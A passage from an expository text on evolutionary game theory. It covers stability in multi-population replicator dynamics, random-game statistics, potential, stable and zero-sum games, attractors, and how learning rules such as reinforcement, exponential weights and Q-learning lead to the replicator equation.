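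With three or more populations, it is no longer enough that at least one always moves back. Suppose three populations influence each other in a circle:

f_1 = 2 − x_1 − 3x_3

f_2 = 2 − x_2 − 3x_1

f_3 = 2 − x_3 − 3x_2

The equilibrium (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), where all agents are indifferent between their strategies, is unstable. Its eigenvalues are −1 and 1/8 ± 0.65i, and because two have a positive real part, the populations oscillate around it more and more widely. This happens even though at least one population is always moving back toward 1/2. Population 1 can move further away only if population 3 deviates in the opposite direction, and the same is true of population 2 with respect to population 1 and of population 3 with respect to population 2. These conditions can't all hold at once, because two of the three populations must be on the same side of 1/2 if all of them deviate.

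Cressman, Garay and Hofbauer (2001), in *Evolutionary Stability Concepts for N-Species Frequency-Dependent Interactions*, distinguish two stability concepts for systems of more than two species. The first, the N-species ESS, guarantees stability only if all residents of a species use the same strategy, possibly a mixed one. The second, RL-stability, guarantees global stability even if members of a species use different strategies.

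It is also an open question whether mixed states that pass the third test are always stable when more than two agents meet at once. Dubey and colleagues conjecture that they are, and found no counterexample in their numerical search. They did find a three-agent game in which a mixed state passes the test but no weight r works, so the proof above doesn't apply. That state is still asymptotically stable.

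### How often random games have several stable equilibria

The examples so far show what can happen, but not how common it is. Song and colleagues generated one million random games for each of several settings, drawing each payoff independently from a standard normal distribution. In every game, each population has two actions, and each agent meets its own population and each of the others with equal weight. They calculated all rest points of the replicator equation and checked which were asymptotically stable.

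| Populations that are mixed | Possible rest points | Chance that each exists | Chance that each exists and is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two populations** | | | |
| none | 4 | 100% | 25% |
| one | 4 | 33.3% | 8.3% |
| both | 1 | 21.6% | 5.4% |
| **Three populations** | | | |
| none | 8 | 100% | 12.5% |
| one | 12 | 26.8% | 3.3% |
| two | 6 | 12.8% | 1.6% |
| all three | 1 | 9.2% | 1.0% |

With two populations, each rest point that exists is stable with probability 1/4, whether it is pure or mixed. In a pure state, each population has a 1/2 chance of preferring the action it uses, so both do with probability 1/4. For a fully mixed state, exchanging the payoffs of the two actions in one population, in the other, or in both leaves the rest point where it is. Together with the original game, this gives four equally likely versions. The rest point is a saddle in two of them. In the other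 two, the eigenvalues have negative real parts in one version and positive real parts in the other, so the rest point is stable in exactly one of the four.

With three populations, each pure or partly mixed rest point is stable with probability 1/8. Song and colleagues have no formula for this probability at the fully mixed rest point, but in their simulations that point was stable in about 10 percent of the games where it existed.

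| Stable equilibria in the same game | Two populations | Three populations |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.74% | 1.30% |
| one | 64.65% | 57.28% |
| two or more | 34.62% | 41.42% |

Most games with several stable equilibria have exactly two. Games with two populations had at most four, and 17 of the million games with three populations had eight. A game with two populations has 5.5 rest points on average, of which 1.4 are stable. About 72 percent of these stable points are pure, 24 percent have one mixed population, and in 4 percent both populations are mixed.

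To isolate the effect of the matching rule, Song and colleagues also drew two-population games with only one kind of encounter.

| Encounters | Both populations mixed | Both mixed and stable | No stable equilibrium | Several stable equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only between populations | 25% | 0% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| both kinds | 21.6% | 5.4% | 0.74% | 34.62% |
| only within populations | 25% | 6.25% | 0% | 43.75% |

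A fully mixed rest point is equally common in the first and last rows, but it is never asymptotically stable in the first. The last two columns of these rows follow from counting. When populations meet only each other, a quarter of the games have a fully mixed equilibrium. In half of these games it is a saddle and there are two strict equilibria, and in the other half it is a centre and there are none. When populations never meet, each one prefers the more common action with probability 1/4, which gives it two stable states. The chance that at least one of the two populations does so is 1 − (3/4)², or 43.75 percent. Encounters within populations therefore make stable mixtures possible, but they also make the outcome depend on the starting state much more often.

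These percentages depend on how we represent uncertainty about the game. When Song and colleagues repeated the two-population analysis by drawing the coefficients of f_1 and f_2 independently, rather than drawing the payoffs, the chance of a fully mixed rest point fell from 21.6 to 8.3 percent. Drawing payoffs makes the coefficients correlated, because the same payoff enters several of them, and this correlation makes it more likely that a population's point of indifference lies between 0 and 1.

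Independent payoffs also leave out most of the structure of real conflicts. In these random games, an agent's payoff against a Hawk from its own population is unrelated to its payoff against a Hawk from another one. The two payoffs are identical under aggregate matching and in the coupled Hawk-Dove game. One agent's gain is also unrelated to its opponent's loss, although the two are typically connected in bargaining and cooperation. On a congested road, every population does worse as traffic increases, but with random payoffs, a population is as likely to prefer the crowded option as the empty one.

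In the main analysis, all payoffs have the same typical size, so no population or kind of encounter matters systematically more than another. The percentages also don't depend on the sizes of the basins of attraction, so a game with two stable equilibria counts as having several even if nearly all starting states lead to the same one. Song and colleagues describe their results as benchmarks for these distributions and suggest repeating the analysis with correlated payoffs or payoffs estimated from data.

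## When play settles down and when it keeps moving

An asymptotically stable equilibrium attracts the states near it, but populations that start elsewhere may end up somewhere else or never settle at all. Some games have a single equilibrium that the populations almost never reach.

### Potential games

In a potential game, one function f of the state describes the incentives of every population. When a few agents switch from one action to another, f rises by the payoff that each of them gains, multiplied by the fraction of all agents who switch. The slope of f with respect to x_i^k is then v^k u_i^k, where v^k is again the fraction of all agents who belong to population k. Under the replicator equation, f changes at the rate

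df/dt = Σ_k v^k Σ_i x_i^k (u_i^k − ū^k)²

The inner sum is the variance of payoffs within population k. It is positive unless all actions in use earn the same payoff, so f rises along every path until the populations approach a rest point. They can't cycle, because that would mean returning to a state with a lower f.

The coupled Hawk-Dove game from the previous section is a potential game for every κ. Its function is

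f = x_1 + x_2 − ¾[(1 − κ)(x_1² + x_2²) + 2κx_1x_2]

At the symmetric state (2/3, 2/3), f is 0.67 for any κ. At complete separation, (1, 0), it is 0.55 if κ = 0.4 and 0.85 if κ = 0.8. The symmetric state is the only peak of f when κ = 0.4, but it is a saddle point between two peaks, (1, 0) and (0, 1), when κ = 0.8. The populations therefore settle from any starting point.

The function exists because the two populations affect each other's incentives equally. In Matching Pennies, more heads in one population makes heads more attractive to the other, but more heads in the second makes heads less attractive to the first, so no such function exists.

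A high value of f doesn't mean that agents are doing well. For a single population playing the Prisoner's Dilemma with Weibull's payoffs, f is x² − 3x, where x is the share of cooperators, so f is highest when everyone defects.

### Two actions and different payoff functions

Under aggregate matching with two actions, we can write the advantage of A in population k as α_k(y − θ_k), where θ_k is its indifference threshold. The number α_k is positive if the population is coordinating and negative if it is anticoordinating. Define

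Φ = y²/2 − Σ_k v^k θ_k x_k

The slope of Φ with respect to x_k is v^k(y − θ_k), so

dΦ/dt = Σ_k v^k α_k x_k(1 − x_k)(y − θ_k)²

If every α_k is positive, Φ rises until the populations reach a rest point, and if every α_k is negative, it falls until they do. When the thresholds differ, the rest points are isolated, so each path converges to one of them. If both actions are present in every population at the start, this rest point is a Nash equilibrium, because otherwise a better action would still be spreading. The populations can differ in their thresholds and in how strongly they respond to y, as long as they all respond in the same direction.

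In the example of Morimoto and colleagues, populations 1 and 2 are coordinating. Population 3 always prefers A and so has no threshold, but setting θ_3 to zero still makes Φ rise whenever population 3 moves towards A. This gives Φ = y²/2 − 0.3x_1 − 0.225x_2. Φ peaks at the two stable equilibria, with values of 0.125 and 0.095. On the line between them, Φ is lowest at the unstable equilibrium, where it is 0.094.

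The argument fails when some populations are coordinating and others are anticoordinating, because the terms of dΦ/dt then have different signs. Suppose two equally large populations have thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, and only the first is coordinating. Φ falls when y is 0.4, because population 1 is indifferent and only population 2 moves, and rises when y is 0.6, because population 2 is indifferent and only population 1 moves.

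The populations don't cycle, however, because they can never return to an earlier state. The quantity z_k = ln(x_k/(1 − x_k))/α_k changes at the rate y − θ_k, so z_1 − z_2 changes at the constant rate θ_2 − θ_1, which is 0.2 here.

They also settle eventually. Let m be the average of y since the start. After a long time t, z_k is roughly t(m − θ_k), so almost everyone in population k uses the action that is better at a total share of m, unless m is very close to θ_k. The current share y is then close to F(m), the fraction of agents for whom A is better at m, so m moves towards F(m). Because m is a single number, it can't cycle under this rule. In the example, F is 1 between the thresholds and 0.5 outside them, so m approaches 0.6. All of population 1 and 20 percent of population 2 end up using A. The same reasoning works for any number of populations with different thresholds.

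Small populations that follow other rules can behave differently. *Characterizing Oscillations in Heterogeneous Populations of Coordinators and Anticoordinators* (2022) studies finite populations whose agents switch to their best reply. These populations can keep fluctuating. *From Discrete to Continuous Binary Best-Response Dynamics* simulates five coordinating groups and one anticoordinating group, which contains 40 percent of the agents. As the number of agents rises from 30 to 3,840, the fluctuations in the total share shrink and eventually disappear.

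### Potential games with any mix of payoff functions

Zusai proves that potential games keep their stability properties under any distribution of payoff functions, including a continuous one in which no two agents have the same payoff function. An isolated equilibrium is asymptotically stable exactly when it is a strict local maximum of the potential function. The theorem covers many rules for switching actions. For the replicator equation, it requires that every type of agent uses all actions at the start and that agents copy only their own type. The second condition is hard to picture with a continuous distribution, because an agent with a unique payoff function has nobody of its own type to copy.

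One way to get such a game is to start from a potential game in which everyone has the same payoffs and give each agent a fixed personal bonus for each action. The new potential function is the old one plus the average bonus agents get from their current actions.

Zusai applies this theorem to firms deciding whether to enter a market. The profit from being active falls as more firms enter, and firms differ in their fixed costs. The potential function has a single peak, where the active firms are those whose fixed costs are below that profit. The market therefore reaches this equilibrium from any starting point under the rules the theorem covers.

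### Stable games

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, consider games that need not have a potential function. They call a game stable if, for any two states x and z,

Σ_k v^k Σ_i (z_i^k − x_i^k)(u_i^k(z) − u_i^k(x)) ≤ 0

In other words, when agents switch actions, the payoffs of the actions they adopt improve by no more than those of the actions they abandon. The game is strictly stable if the sum is negative for any two different states, and null stable if it is always zero.

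Rock-Paper-Scissors played in a single population is a strictly stable game if the gain from a win is larger than the loss from a defeat, null stable if they are equal, and neither if the loss is larger.

A strictly stable game has only one Nash equilibrium, and the replicator equation leads to it from every state in which all actions are present. The relative entropy between the equilibrium and the current state falls along the way. In a null stable game, the equilibrium may be only neutrally stable, and closed orbits can occur.

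Hofbauer and Sandholm also prove that a stable game is null stable if agents never meet their own population. With two populations and linear payoffs, every term in the sum is then a change in one population multiplied by a change in the other. If the sum were negative for some shift in behaviour, reversing the shift in only one population would make it positive. Strict stability therefore requires encounters within populations, as asymptotically stable mixtures do.

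Strictly stable games have a practical advantage over potential games because they stay strictly stable when payoffs change slightly. Strict stability consists of inequalities, which can still hold if, for example, drivers on one route delay those on another slightly more than they are delayed in return. A potential function requires exact equalities between the effects that agents have on each other, and small changes in payoffs usually break them.

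However, convergence in stable games depends more on how agents choose. Hofbauer and Sandholm construct a rule under which agents switch only to actions that earn more than average, yet play still cycles in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors. They also consider the convergence result for the replicator equation less robust than those for several other rules. Zusai (2020), in *Gains in evolutionary dynamics*, explains that when an action becomes too common in a stable game, its relative payoff falls, which discourages agents from using it. But agents who imitate also encounter a common action more often, which makes them more likely to copy it.

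### Zero-sum games and recurrence

*From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* considers any number of populations whose agents meet in pairs, within or between populations, where one agent's gain is always the other's loss. If the game has an equilibrium in which every population uses all its actions, the replicator equation is recurrent, meaning that from almost every starting state, the populations return arbitrarily close to that state infinitely often.

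The proof uses the fact that the dynamics preserve volume in logarithmic coordinates. The relative entropy between the equilibrium and the current state, summed over the populations, also stays constant, so no action's share can approach zero. A region of states that keeps its volume and can't spread out indefinitely must eventually overlap its earlier position. The closed orbits of Matching Pennies are the simplest case. With more actions or populations, a path can return very close to its start without ever repeating exactly.

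*Hamiltonian Evolutionary Games* (Alishah and Duarte, 2014) generalises the conserved quantity. If all encounters are zero-sum, Σ q_i ln x_i, summed over all actions in all populations, stays constant. The q_i must solve the equations for an equilibrium at which all actions earn the same, but some q_i may be negative. A conserved quantity can therefore exist even if the game has no equilibrium that uses all actions, but in that case it doesn't keep the populations away from the boundary.

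In a single population without such an equilibrium, the actions that no equilibrium uses die out. The shares of the remaining actions may or may not settle. *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* adds a fourth action, Fork, to Rock-Paper-Scissors, and Fork loses 10 against each of the others. If all four actions start with equal shares, Fork disappears and the other three end up with a third each. If Rock, Paper, Scissors and Fork start with shares of 3/16, 5/16, 1/4 and 1/4, Fork also disappears, but the shares of the other three cycle forever.

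Recurrent paths can be chaotic: tiny differences between starting states grow until the paths no longer resemble each other. When two populations have three actions each, the state has four independent shares. The conserved quantity confines each path to three dimensions, which is enough for chaos. In 2002, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer found chaos in simulations of two learners playing a zero-sum version of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which one player gains from ties.

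We can still predict the average shares. For two actions i and j in the same population, ln(x_i/x_j) changes at the rate u_i − u_j. In a recurrent game this logarithm stays within fixed bounds, so the average of u_i − u_j approaches zero over time. Since payoffs are linear in the shares, the average shares approach an equilibrium. In the inspection game, the average shares over each full cycle equal the equilibrium shares, however wide the swings are.

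### Cycles between nearly pure states

Averages can also fail to settle. In a game that Jordan published in 1993, three populations with two actions meet only each other. Population 1 wants to match population 2, population 2 wants to match population 3, and population 3 wants to differ from population 1. An agent earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. The shares of A change according to

dx_1/dt = x_1(1 − x_1)(2x_2 − 1)

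dx_2/dt = x_2(1 − x_2)(2x_3 − 1)

dx_3/dt = x_3(1 − x_3)(1 − 2x_1)

The only equilibrium is an even split in all three populations. Its eigenvalues are −0.5 and 0.25 ± 0.43i, so it is unstable. Apart from special starting states, the populations spiral outwards until they move between six nearly pure states in a fixed order.

| Actions of populations 1, 2 and 3 | Population that gains by switching |
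|---|---|
| A, A, A | 3 |
| A, A, B | 2 |
| A, B, B | 1 |
| B, B, B | 3 |
| B, B, A | 2 |
| B, A, A | 1 |

The populations stay near each state longer than they stayed near the previous one. After population 3 switches from A to B, the share of it still using A shrinks during the next two stays. In the third stay, A spreads again as fast as it declined, so this stay lasts about as long as the previous two combined. If two successive stays last 10 and 16 time units, the next three last about 26, 42 and 68. Eventually, each stay is about 1.6 times as long as the one before, and each full round is about 18 times as long.

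Each stay makes up about 38 percent of all the time elapsed by its end, so the average shares keep swinging. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* describes four-step cycles as an exception, because their averages converge to an equilibrium.

Real populations couldn't continue like this for long. At the start of a stay that lasts 68 time units, the action that will end it makes up about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ of its population. In any finite population, that action would already have died out unless agents occasionally tried it at random.

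Agents do better in the cycle than at the equilibrium. In each of the six states, two of the three populations get what they want, so the average payoff is about 2/3, compared with 1/2 at the equilibrium. In other versions of Jordan's game, this advantage can be arbitrarily large.

*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* also gives an efficient test of whether a given sequence of pure states can repeat stably. The answer is the same for the replicator equation and for best-response dynamics, in which agents gradually switch to whichever action is currently best. A cycle can pass this test even if some population could gain by leaving it. Such a cycle attracts a range of starting states in which all actions are present, but it usually isn't an attractor, because some states near it lead elsewhere.

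### Finding attractors from the graph of better replies

An attractor is a smallest possible set of states that play approaches from anywhere nearby. It can be a single equilibrium, a cycle or something more complicated. When agents interact only with members of other populations, we can use the network of better replies between pure states, introduced earlier, to narrow down the possible attractors.

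*Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* builds on a proof that every attractor contains at least one sink equilibrium, a group of connected pure states that the network's arrows never lead out of. Because the dynamics preserve volume, an attractor must include states in which some action is missing. The same argument applies to the smaller game without that action, and repeating it shows that the attractor contains a pure state. From there, the populations can follow the arrows to a sink equilibrium.

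The number of attractors is finite and no larger than the number of sink equilibria, even in games with chaotic paths. A computer can find all sink equilibria in time almost proportional to the size of the payoff table, whereas no efficient method is known for finding a Nash equilibrium in general.

The 2025 paper disproves a conjecture that each sink equilibrium belongs to its own attractor. Suppose that at some pure state in a sink equilibrium, each of two populations would gain by switching alone, and either switch leads to another state in the sink equilibrium. If some members of both populations switch at the same time, some of the agents who meet will both have switched. This combination lies outside the sink equilibrium if no arrow leads to it. The attractor then has to include mixed states that the network doesn't show. By joining several copies of a game with this property, the paper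 constructs a two-player game with two sink equilibria but only one attractor.

In some classes of games, the sink equilibria determine the attractors exactly. In potential games, the attractors are the sink equilibria themselves. According to *Preference graphs*, a zero-sum game has only one attractor, which its sink equilibrium fully determines. In Matching Pennies, however, that attractor is again the whole state space.

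None of this applies to populations whose members also play against each other. In a single population playing Hawk-Dove, for example, the mixture of two thirds Hawks is an attractor that contains no pure state, so looking only at pure states would miss it.

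## How individual learning rules lead to the replicator equation

So far, x^k has described a population whose members each use one action and copy one another. It can also describe a single learner k, who picks action i with probability x_i^k. These probabilities approximately follow the replicator equation under several simple rules for learning from one's own payoffs.

### Cross's reinforcement rule

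In 1973 the economist John Cross proposed a rule in which a learner becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just done, especially if the payoff was high. After using action i and receiving a payoff u between 0 and 1, the learner changes its probabilities as follows:

x_i → x_i + ηu(1 − x_i), and x_j → x_j − ηu x_j for every other action j

The step size η determines how strongly the learner responds to a single payoff. The learner doesn't need to know the game or see what its opponent did.

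In a Hawk-Dove game where a territory is worth 4 and a fight costs 6, adding 2 to all payoffs and dividing by 10 brings them into the required range. Suppose the learner plays Hawk with probability 0.6, its opponent plays Hawk with probability 0.5, and η is 0.1.

| Learner | Opponent | Probability | Payoff | Change in the learner's probability of Hawk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | Hawk | 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.004 |
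| Hawk | Dove | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.024 |
| Dove | Hawk | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.012 |
| Dove | Dove | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.024 |

Every payoff reinforces the action that earned it, even if the other action would have earned more. The probability of playing Hawk still rises by an average of 0.0012 per encounter, because Hawk earns 0.35 on average and Dove earns 0.30.

In general, the learner uses action i with probability x_i, which raises x_i by ηu_i(1 − x_i) on average. It uses another action j with probability x_j, which lowers x_i by ηu_j x_i. The expected change is therefore

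ηx_i[(1 − x_i)u_i − Σ_{j≠i} x_j u_j] = ηx_i(u_i − ū)

This is the replicator equation multiplied by η. If one unit of time contains 1/η encounters, the expected change per unit of time matches the equation.

The actual change depends on chance. In the example, a single encounter can move the probability of Hawk by 0.024, which is 20 times the average change. *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) proves that the learning process approaches the replicator equation in a continuous-time limit, where steps become smaller and encounters correspondingly more frequent. Over one unit of time, the learner takes 1/η steps whose size is proportional to η, so the random deviations add up to an amount proportional to √η. Reducing η from 0.1 to 0.001 makes these deviations about ten times smaller, but the learner then needs 1,000 encounters instead of 10 to move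 as far.

A small step size therefore keeps a learner close to the replicator equation, just as a large population does for agents who copy each other. In the model of Benaïm and Weibull, the share of a population of N agents playing each strategy changes in steps of 1/N. In both cases, the approximation holds over a fixed period but not indefinitely.

For example, two Hawk-Dove learners who start with equal probabilities approach the mixed equilibrium under the replicator equation. But that equilibrium is a saddle, so any difference between the learners that arises by chance eventually grows. *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (2011) plots a noisy run from such a start, in which both learners initially give the same action a probability of 10 percent and update after every five rounds.

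### Exponential weights

Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014), in *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization*, analyse learners who keep a score y_i for each action. In every round, the learner adds ηu_i to the score, whether or not it used the action. It then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of their scores:

x_i = e^(y_i) / Σ_j e^(y_j)

The log odds between two actions, ln(x_i/x_j), are therefore the difference between their scores. This difference changes by η(u_i − u_j) each round, so its total change since the start is η times how much more action i would have earned than action j.

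In the Hawk-Dove example with the original payoffs, Hawk earns 1.5 on average against an opponent who plays Hawk half the time, and Dove earns 1. If the learner plays Hawk with probability 0.6, its odds of playing Hawk are 1.5 to 1. With η = 0.1, one update multiplies these odds by e^0.05, to about 1.577, and the probability rises by 0.0119 to 0.6119. The replicator equation predicts almost the same rise, 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.012.

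The two agree exactly in continuous time, when the scores grow at the rates u_i. The logarithm of x_i is y_i minus the logarithm of the sum in the denominator, so it changes at the rate

d(ln x_i)/dt = u_i − Σ_j x_j u_j = u_i − ū

Multiplying both sides by x_i gives the replicator equation. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré, 2026) uses the same relation to interpret x as an agent's beliefs. Payoffs then act as evidence for or against each action, and an action's log-probability grows when its evidence is better than average.

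To update every score, the learner needs to know what its unused actions would have earned. It can calculate this if it knows its own payoffs and sees what the opponent did. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm describe a standard substitute for a learner that sees only the payoff it received. The learner divides this payoff by the probability of the action it chose, uses the result to update that action's score, and leaves the other scores unchanged. The estimate is right on average, because a rarely used action gets a correspondingly larger increase each time the learner uses it. But it can be very noisy. A payoff of 2 from an action with a probability of 1 percent counts as 200, so η must be small enough to keep one such estimate from changing the learner's behavior too much.

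The step size can also shrink over time. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2014) derives the replicator equation for this case by treating each round as lasting as long as its step size. If the step sizes are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the first 1,000 rounds cover about 7.5 time units, so late rounds change little.

Other ways of turning scores into probabilities lead to other equations. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm also consider learners who choose the probabilities closest to their scores in Euclidean distance. When two actions, A and B, have positive probability, the probability of A changes at the rate ½(u_A − u_B), without the factor x(1 − x). An inferior action can disappear in finite time and return if its score recovers, whereas under exponential weights its probability never reaches zero.

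### Q-learning and exploration

Q-learning is a standard algorithm in artificial intelligence. In its simplest form, the learner keeps an estimate Q_i of what each action pays. After using action i and receiving u, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the new payoff:

Q_i → Q_i + η(u − Q_i)

The estimate is a moving average, so unlike a score it doesn't grow without limit. The softmax rule, a common way of choosing actions, sets x_i proportional to e^(Q_i/T). The exploration rate T determines how often the learner chooses actions it estimates to be worse.

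To derive the equation, suppose that the learner updates all estimates together and that they follow expected payoffs, so dQ_i/dt = u_i − Q_i. As before, we differentiate ln x_i. The softmax rule implies that Q_i equals T ln x_i plus a number that is the same for all actions and cancels. If we measure time in units T times as long, the result is

dx_i/dt = x_i(u_i − ū) − T x_i(ln x_i − Σ_j x_j ln x_j)

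*Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) gives a similar derivation for two players. In *The Dynamics of Q-learning in Population Games* (2022), Hu, Leung and colleagues credit the equation to Karl Tuyls and co-authors and to Yuzuru Sato and James Crutchfield, who derived it in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*.

The last term pushes the probabilities towards an even mixture, which has the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly the learner spreads its choices. With two actions, the equation becomes

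dx/dt = x(1 − x)[u_A − u_B − T ln(x/(1 − x))]

Suppose Hawk has a constant advantage of 0.5. A learner who follows the replicator equation approaches always playing Hawk. A learner with T = 0.1 instead settles at playing Hawk 99.3 percent of the time, and one with T = 0.5 does so only 73 percent of the time.

Forgetting has the same effect as exploration. In *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (2011), learners with exponential weights lose a fraction λ of their accumulated scores in each round and then add the new payoffs multiplied by β. When λ and β are small, this gives the equation above with T = λ/β. Without forgetting (λ = 0), the equation reduces to the ordinary replicator equation.

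Hu and colleagues point out that ordinary Q-learning violates one of the assumptions, because it updates only the estimate for the action just taken. The estimate for an action chosen 2 percent of the time therefore changes about 50 times more slowly than the equation assumes. The assumption holds if learners interact many times before each update. It also holds for frequency-adjusted Q-learning, a variant that takes larger steps for rarely used actions.

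With ordinary Q-learning, a learner's current choice probabilities alone don't determine how those probabilities will change. Suppose one learner values both actions at 0 and another values both at 4. Both choose each action with equal probability, so the replicator equation treats them as identical. If each uses A and receives 2, the first becomes more likely to use A again and the second less likely.

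### One learner in each role, or many

When each role has one learner, the equation for role-separated matching applies, because a learner doesn't meet itself and its payoffs depend only on what the others do. Only strict equilibria are therefore asymptotically stable under this equation, whether it describes a few learners or large populations. Two learners who play Hawk-Dove against each other tend towards one Hawk and one Dove, although each could mix.

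Borkar, Jain and Rangarajan (1998) extend this in *Collective Behaviour and Diversity in Economic Communities* to a community of N agents with identical payoffs, where each agent has its own replicator equation and meets all the others. They find that agents playing Hawk-Dove each end up playing only Hawk or only Dove, and that the proportion of Hawks approaches that of the single-population equilibrium as N grows. More generally, if the payoffs satisfy certain inequalities and the community is large enough, every agent settles on one action while the community keeps using all of them. They offer this as a model of how specialised trades could arise without planning.

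With the payoffs used above, Hawk is better when fewer than two thirds of an agent's opponents are Hawks. If 8 of 12 agents are Hawks, each Hawk meets 7 Hawks among its 11 opponents and each Dove meets 8, so no agent has a reason to switch. Any 8 of the 12 agents can be the Hawks, which gives 495 strict equilibria. In another equilibrium, all agents play Hawk with probability 2/3. Agents who start with identical probabilities approach this equilibrium, but it is unstable because any differences between the agents grow.

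These differences grow more slowly in larger communities, because any two agents face almost the same opponents. If payoffs are averages over all opponents, small differences among N agents grow at the rate (2/3)/(N − 1), so they double about every 11 time units among 12 agents and about every 1,000 among 1,000 agents.

Aggregate matching and coupled matching require many learners in each group, because members must be able to meet others from their own group. In a very large group, members who share a payoff function face the same payoffs. If they start with the same probabilities and follow the replicator equation, their probabilities stay equal, and the group's share of A follows the same equation.

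If the learners start with different probabilities of choosing A, each acts like a small population of its own. The group's share x of A then changes at the rate d × (x(1 − x) − V), as it does for several populations in which A has the same advantage d, except that V is now the variance of the members' probabilities. If half of the members start at 0.9 and the other half at 0.1, V is 0.16, so the group initially moves at 36 percent of the speed given by the group-level equation. If every member uses a single action with certainty, the group doesn't move, because these learners never try anything else.

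The differences between members can last, so a single number can't always describe the group. The log-odds of all members change at the same rate d, so the gap in log-odds between any two members stays constant. Suppose a very large group plays Hawk-Dove, and half of its members start with a 0.9 probability of playing Hawk and half with 0.1. The average probability reaches two thirds, but members of the first half then play Hawk 98 percent of the time and members of the second half 36 percent.

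Lahkar and Seymour (2013), in *Reinforcement learning in population games*, therefore follow the whole distribution of probabilities in a population of Cross learners, using a partial differential equation that includes the replicator equation as a special case. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) uses a similar equation to study such populations without simulating every agent.

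For Q-learners, Hu and colleagues track the distribution of estimates instead of probabilities. They simulated 1,000 agents choosing between Mac and Windows, where Mac became more attractive as its share rose. At first, Mac had the higher payoff if its share exceeded 20 percent. After time 10, that threshold rose to 50 percent. When agents started with different estimates, the replicator equation with exploration predicted that nearly all of them would choose Mac, but the population settled on Windows in all 100 runs. This was probably because the agents learned more slowly than the equation assumes, so Mac's share hadn't passed 50 percent when the threshold rose.

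### Different learning speeds

If learners in population k adjust at speed γ_k, this number multiplies their equation:

dx_i^k/dt = γ_k x_i^k (u_i^k − ū^k)

Doubling γ_k has the same effect as doubling all of population k's payoffs. Neither change affects the rest points or which equilibria are strict, but either can change which equilibrium the learners reach. Suppose two Hawk-Dove learners start by playing Hawk with probabilities of 30 and 20 percent. If they learn at the same speed, the first ends up playing Hawk and the second Dove. If the second learns twice as fast, its probability of playing Hawk passes two thirds before the first's does. The first then does better by playing Dove, and the roles are reversed.

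In the inspection game, orbits stay closed when the populations learn at different speeds, but their periods change. If inspectors learn four times as fast, small cycles take about 3.2 time units instead of 6.4. When agents also meet members of their own population, learning speeds can change stability. In the random game from Song and colleagues, for example, a mixed state becomes unstable if one population adapts too quickly.

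In Q-learning, the speed is η/T, so an agent that explores less reacts more strongly to a given change in its estimates. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* allows each player its own exploration rate and rescales time separately for each player, which removes the difference in speed but leaves the rest points unchanged. *Sato-Crutchfield formulation for some Evolutionary Games* keeps a separate payoff factor and entropy factor for each agent.

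An agent's learning speed can also change over time. In a model by Ido Erev and Alvin Roth, which Mertikopoulos and Sandholm discuss, a learner adds each positive payoff to the score of the action it used and chooses actions in proportion to their scores. This gives the replicator equation with its rates of change divided by the learner's total score. That total grows with each payoff, so learning slows with experience, and it slows faster for an agent that earns more.

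### Analysing multi-agent learning

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several algorithms learn at the same time, so each one faces opponents whose behaviour keeps changing. Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that an algorithm can treat the others as part of a fixed environment only while they aren't learning. The replicator equations don't assume a fixed environment, because each learner's payoffs change with the others' action probabilities. *Mutation-bias learning* (Bauer, West and colleagues, 2026) uses evolutionary dynamics to study when such algorithms converge.

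An action can be a whole strategy rather than a single move. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey a method that treats strategies as actions and estimates their payoffs by simulation. Researchers have applied it to poker, auctions, Go and StarCraft. In the survey's example, three bidders compete in a series of auctions and bid 30, 50 or 70 percent of what each item is currently worth to them. If all bid 30 percent, each earns 51.5 on average. A bidder who alone switches earns 44.2 at 50 percent and 28.9 at 70 percent. Everyone bidding 30 percent is therefore a strict equilibrium among these three strategies, and so asymptotically stable under the replicator equation.

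*Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* (Tuyls, Pérolat and colleagues, 2018) simplifies the search for equilibria when the two roles have different payoffs. It splits the game into two single-population games, one using only the first player's payoffs and the other only the second player's.

Suppose two people choose between the opera and a film and get nothing unless they choose the same one. The first gets 3 at the opera and 2 at the film, and the second gets 2 at the opera and 3 at the film. In their mixed equilibrium, the first chooses the opera with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. In a single population with the first player's payoffs, the fraction choosing the opera at the mixed equilibrium is 0.4, and with the second player's payoffs it is 0.6. The numbers are swapped because in the two-player game each player's mixture has to make the other player indifferent.

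We can study a two-player game as two single-population games, one with each player's payoffs, if both players use the same set of actions at the equilibrium. Every action in the second player's mixture is then a best reply to that mixture under the first player's payoffs, so the mixture is an equilibrium of the single-population game with those payoffs. Likewise, the first player's mixture is an equilibrium of the game with the second player's payoffs. With three actions per player, we can study two triangles instead of a four-dimensional space.

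The decomposition misses equilibria in which the players use different actions, such as one Hawk and one Dove. It also doesn't preserve stability, since the mixed equilibrium of Hawk-Dove is asymptotically stable in a single population but a saddle for two learners.

The equation adjusts the probability of each action separately, which many modern algorithms don't do. A neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so learning in one can change behaviour in others. Wellman and colleagues add that a network may not be able to represent every strategy.

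Even in a single situation, the choice of parameters matters. Suppose an agent has one adjustable number per action, uses the softmax rule with T = 1, and changes these numbers in the direction that raises its expected payoff fastest. This method, called policy gradient, gives

dx/dt = 2x²(1 − x)²(u_A − u_B)

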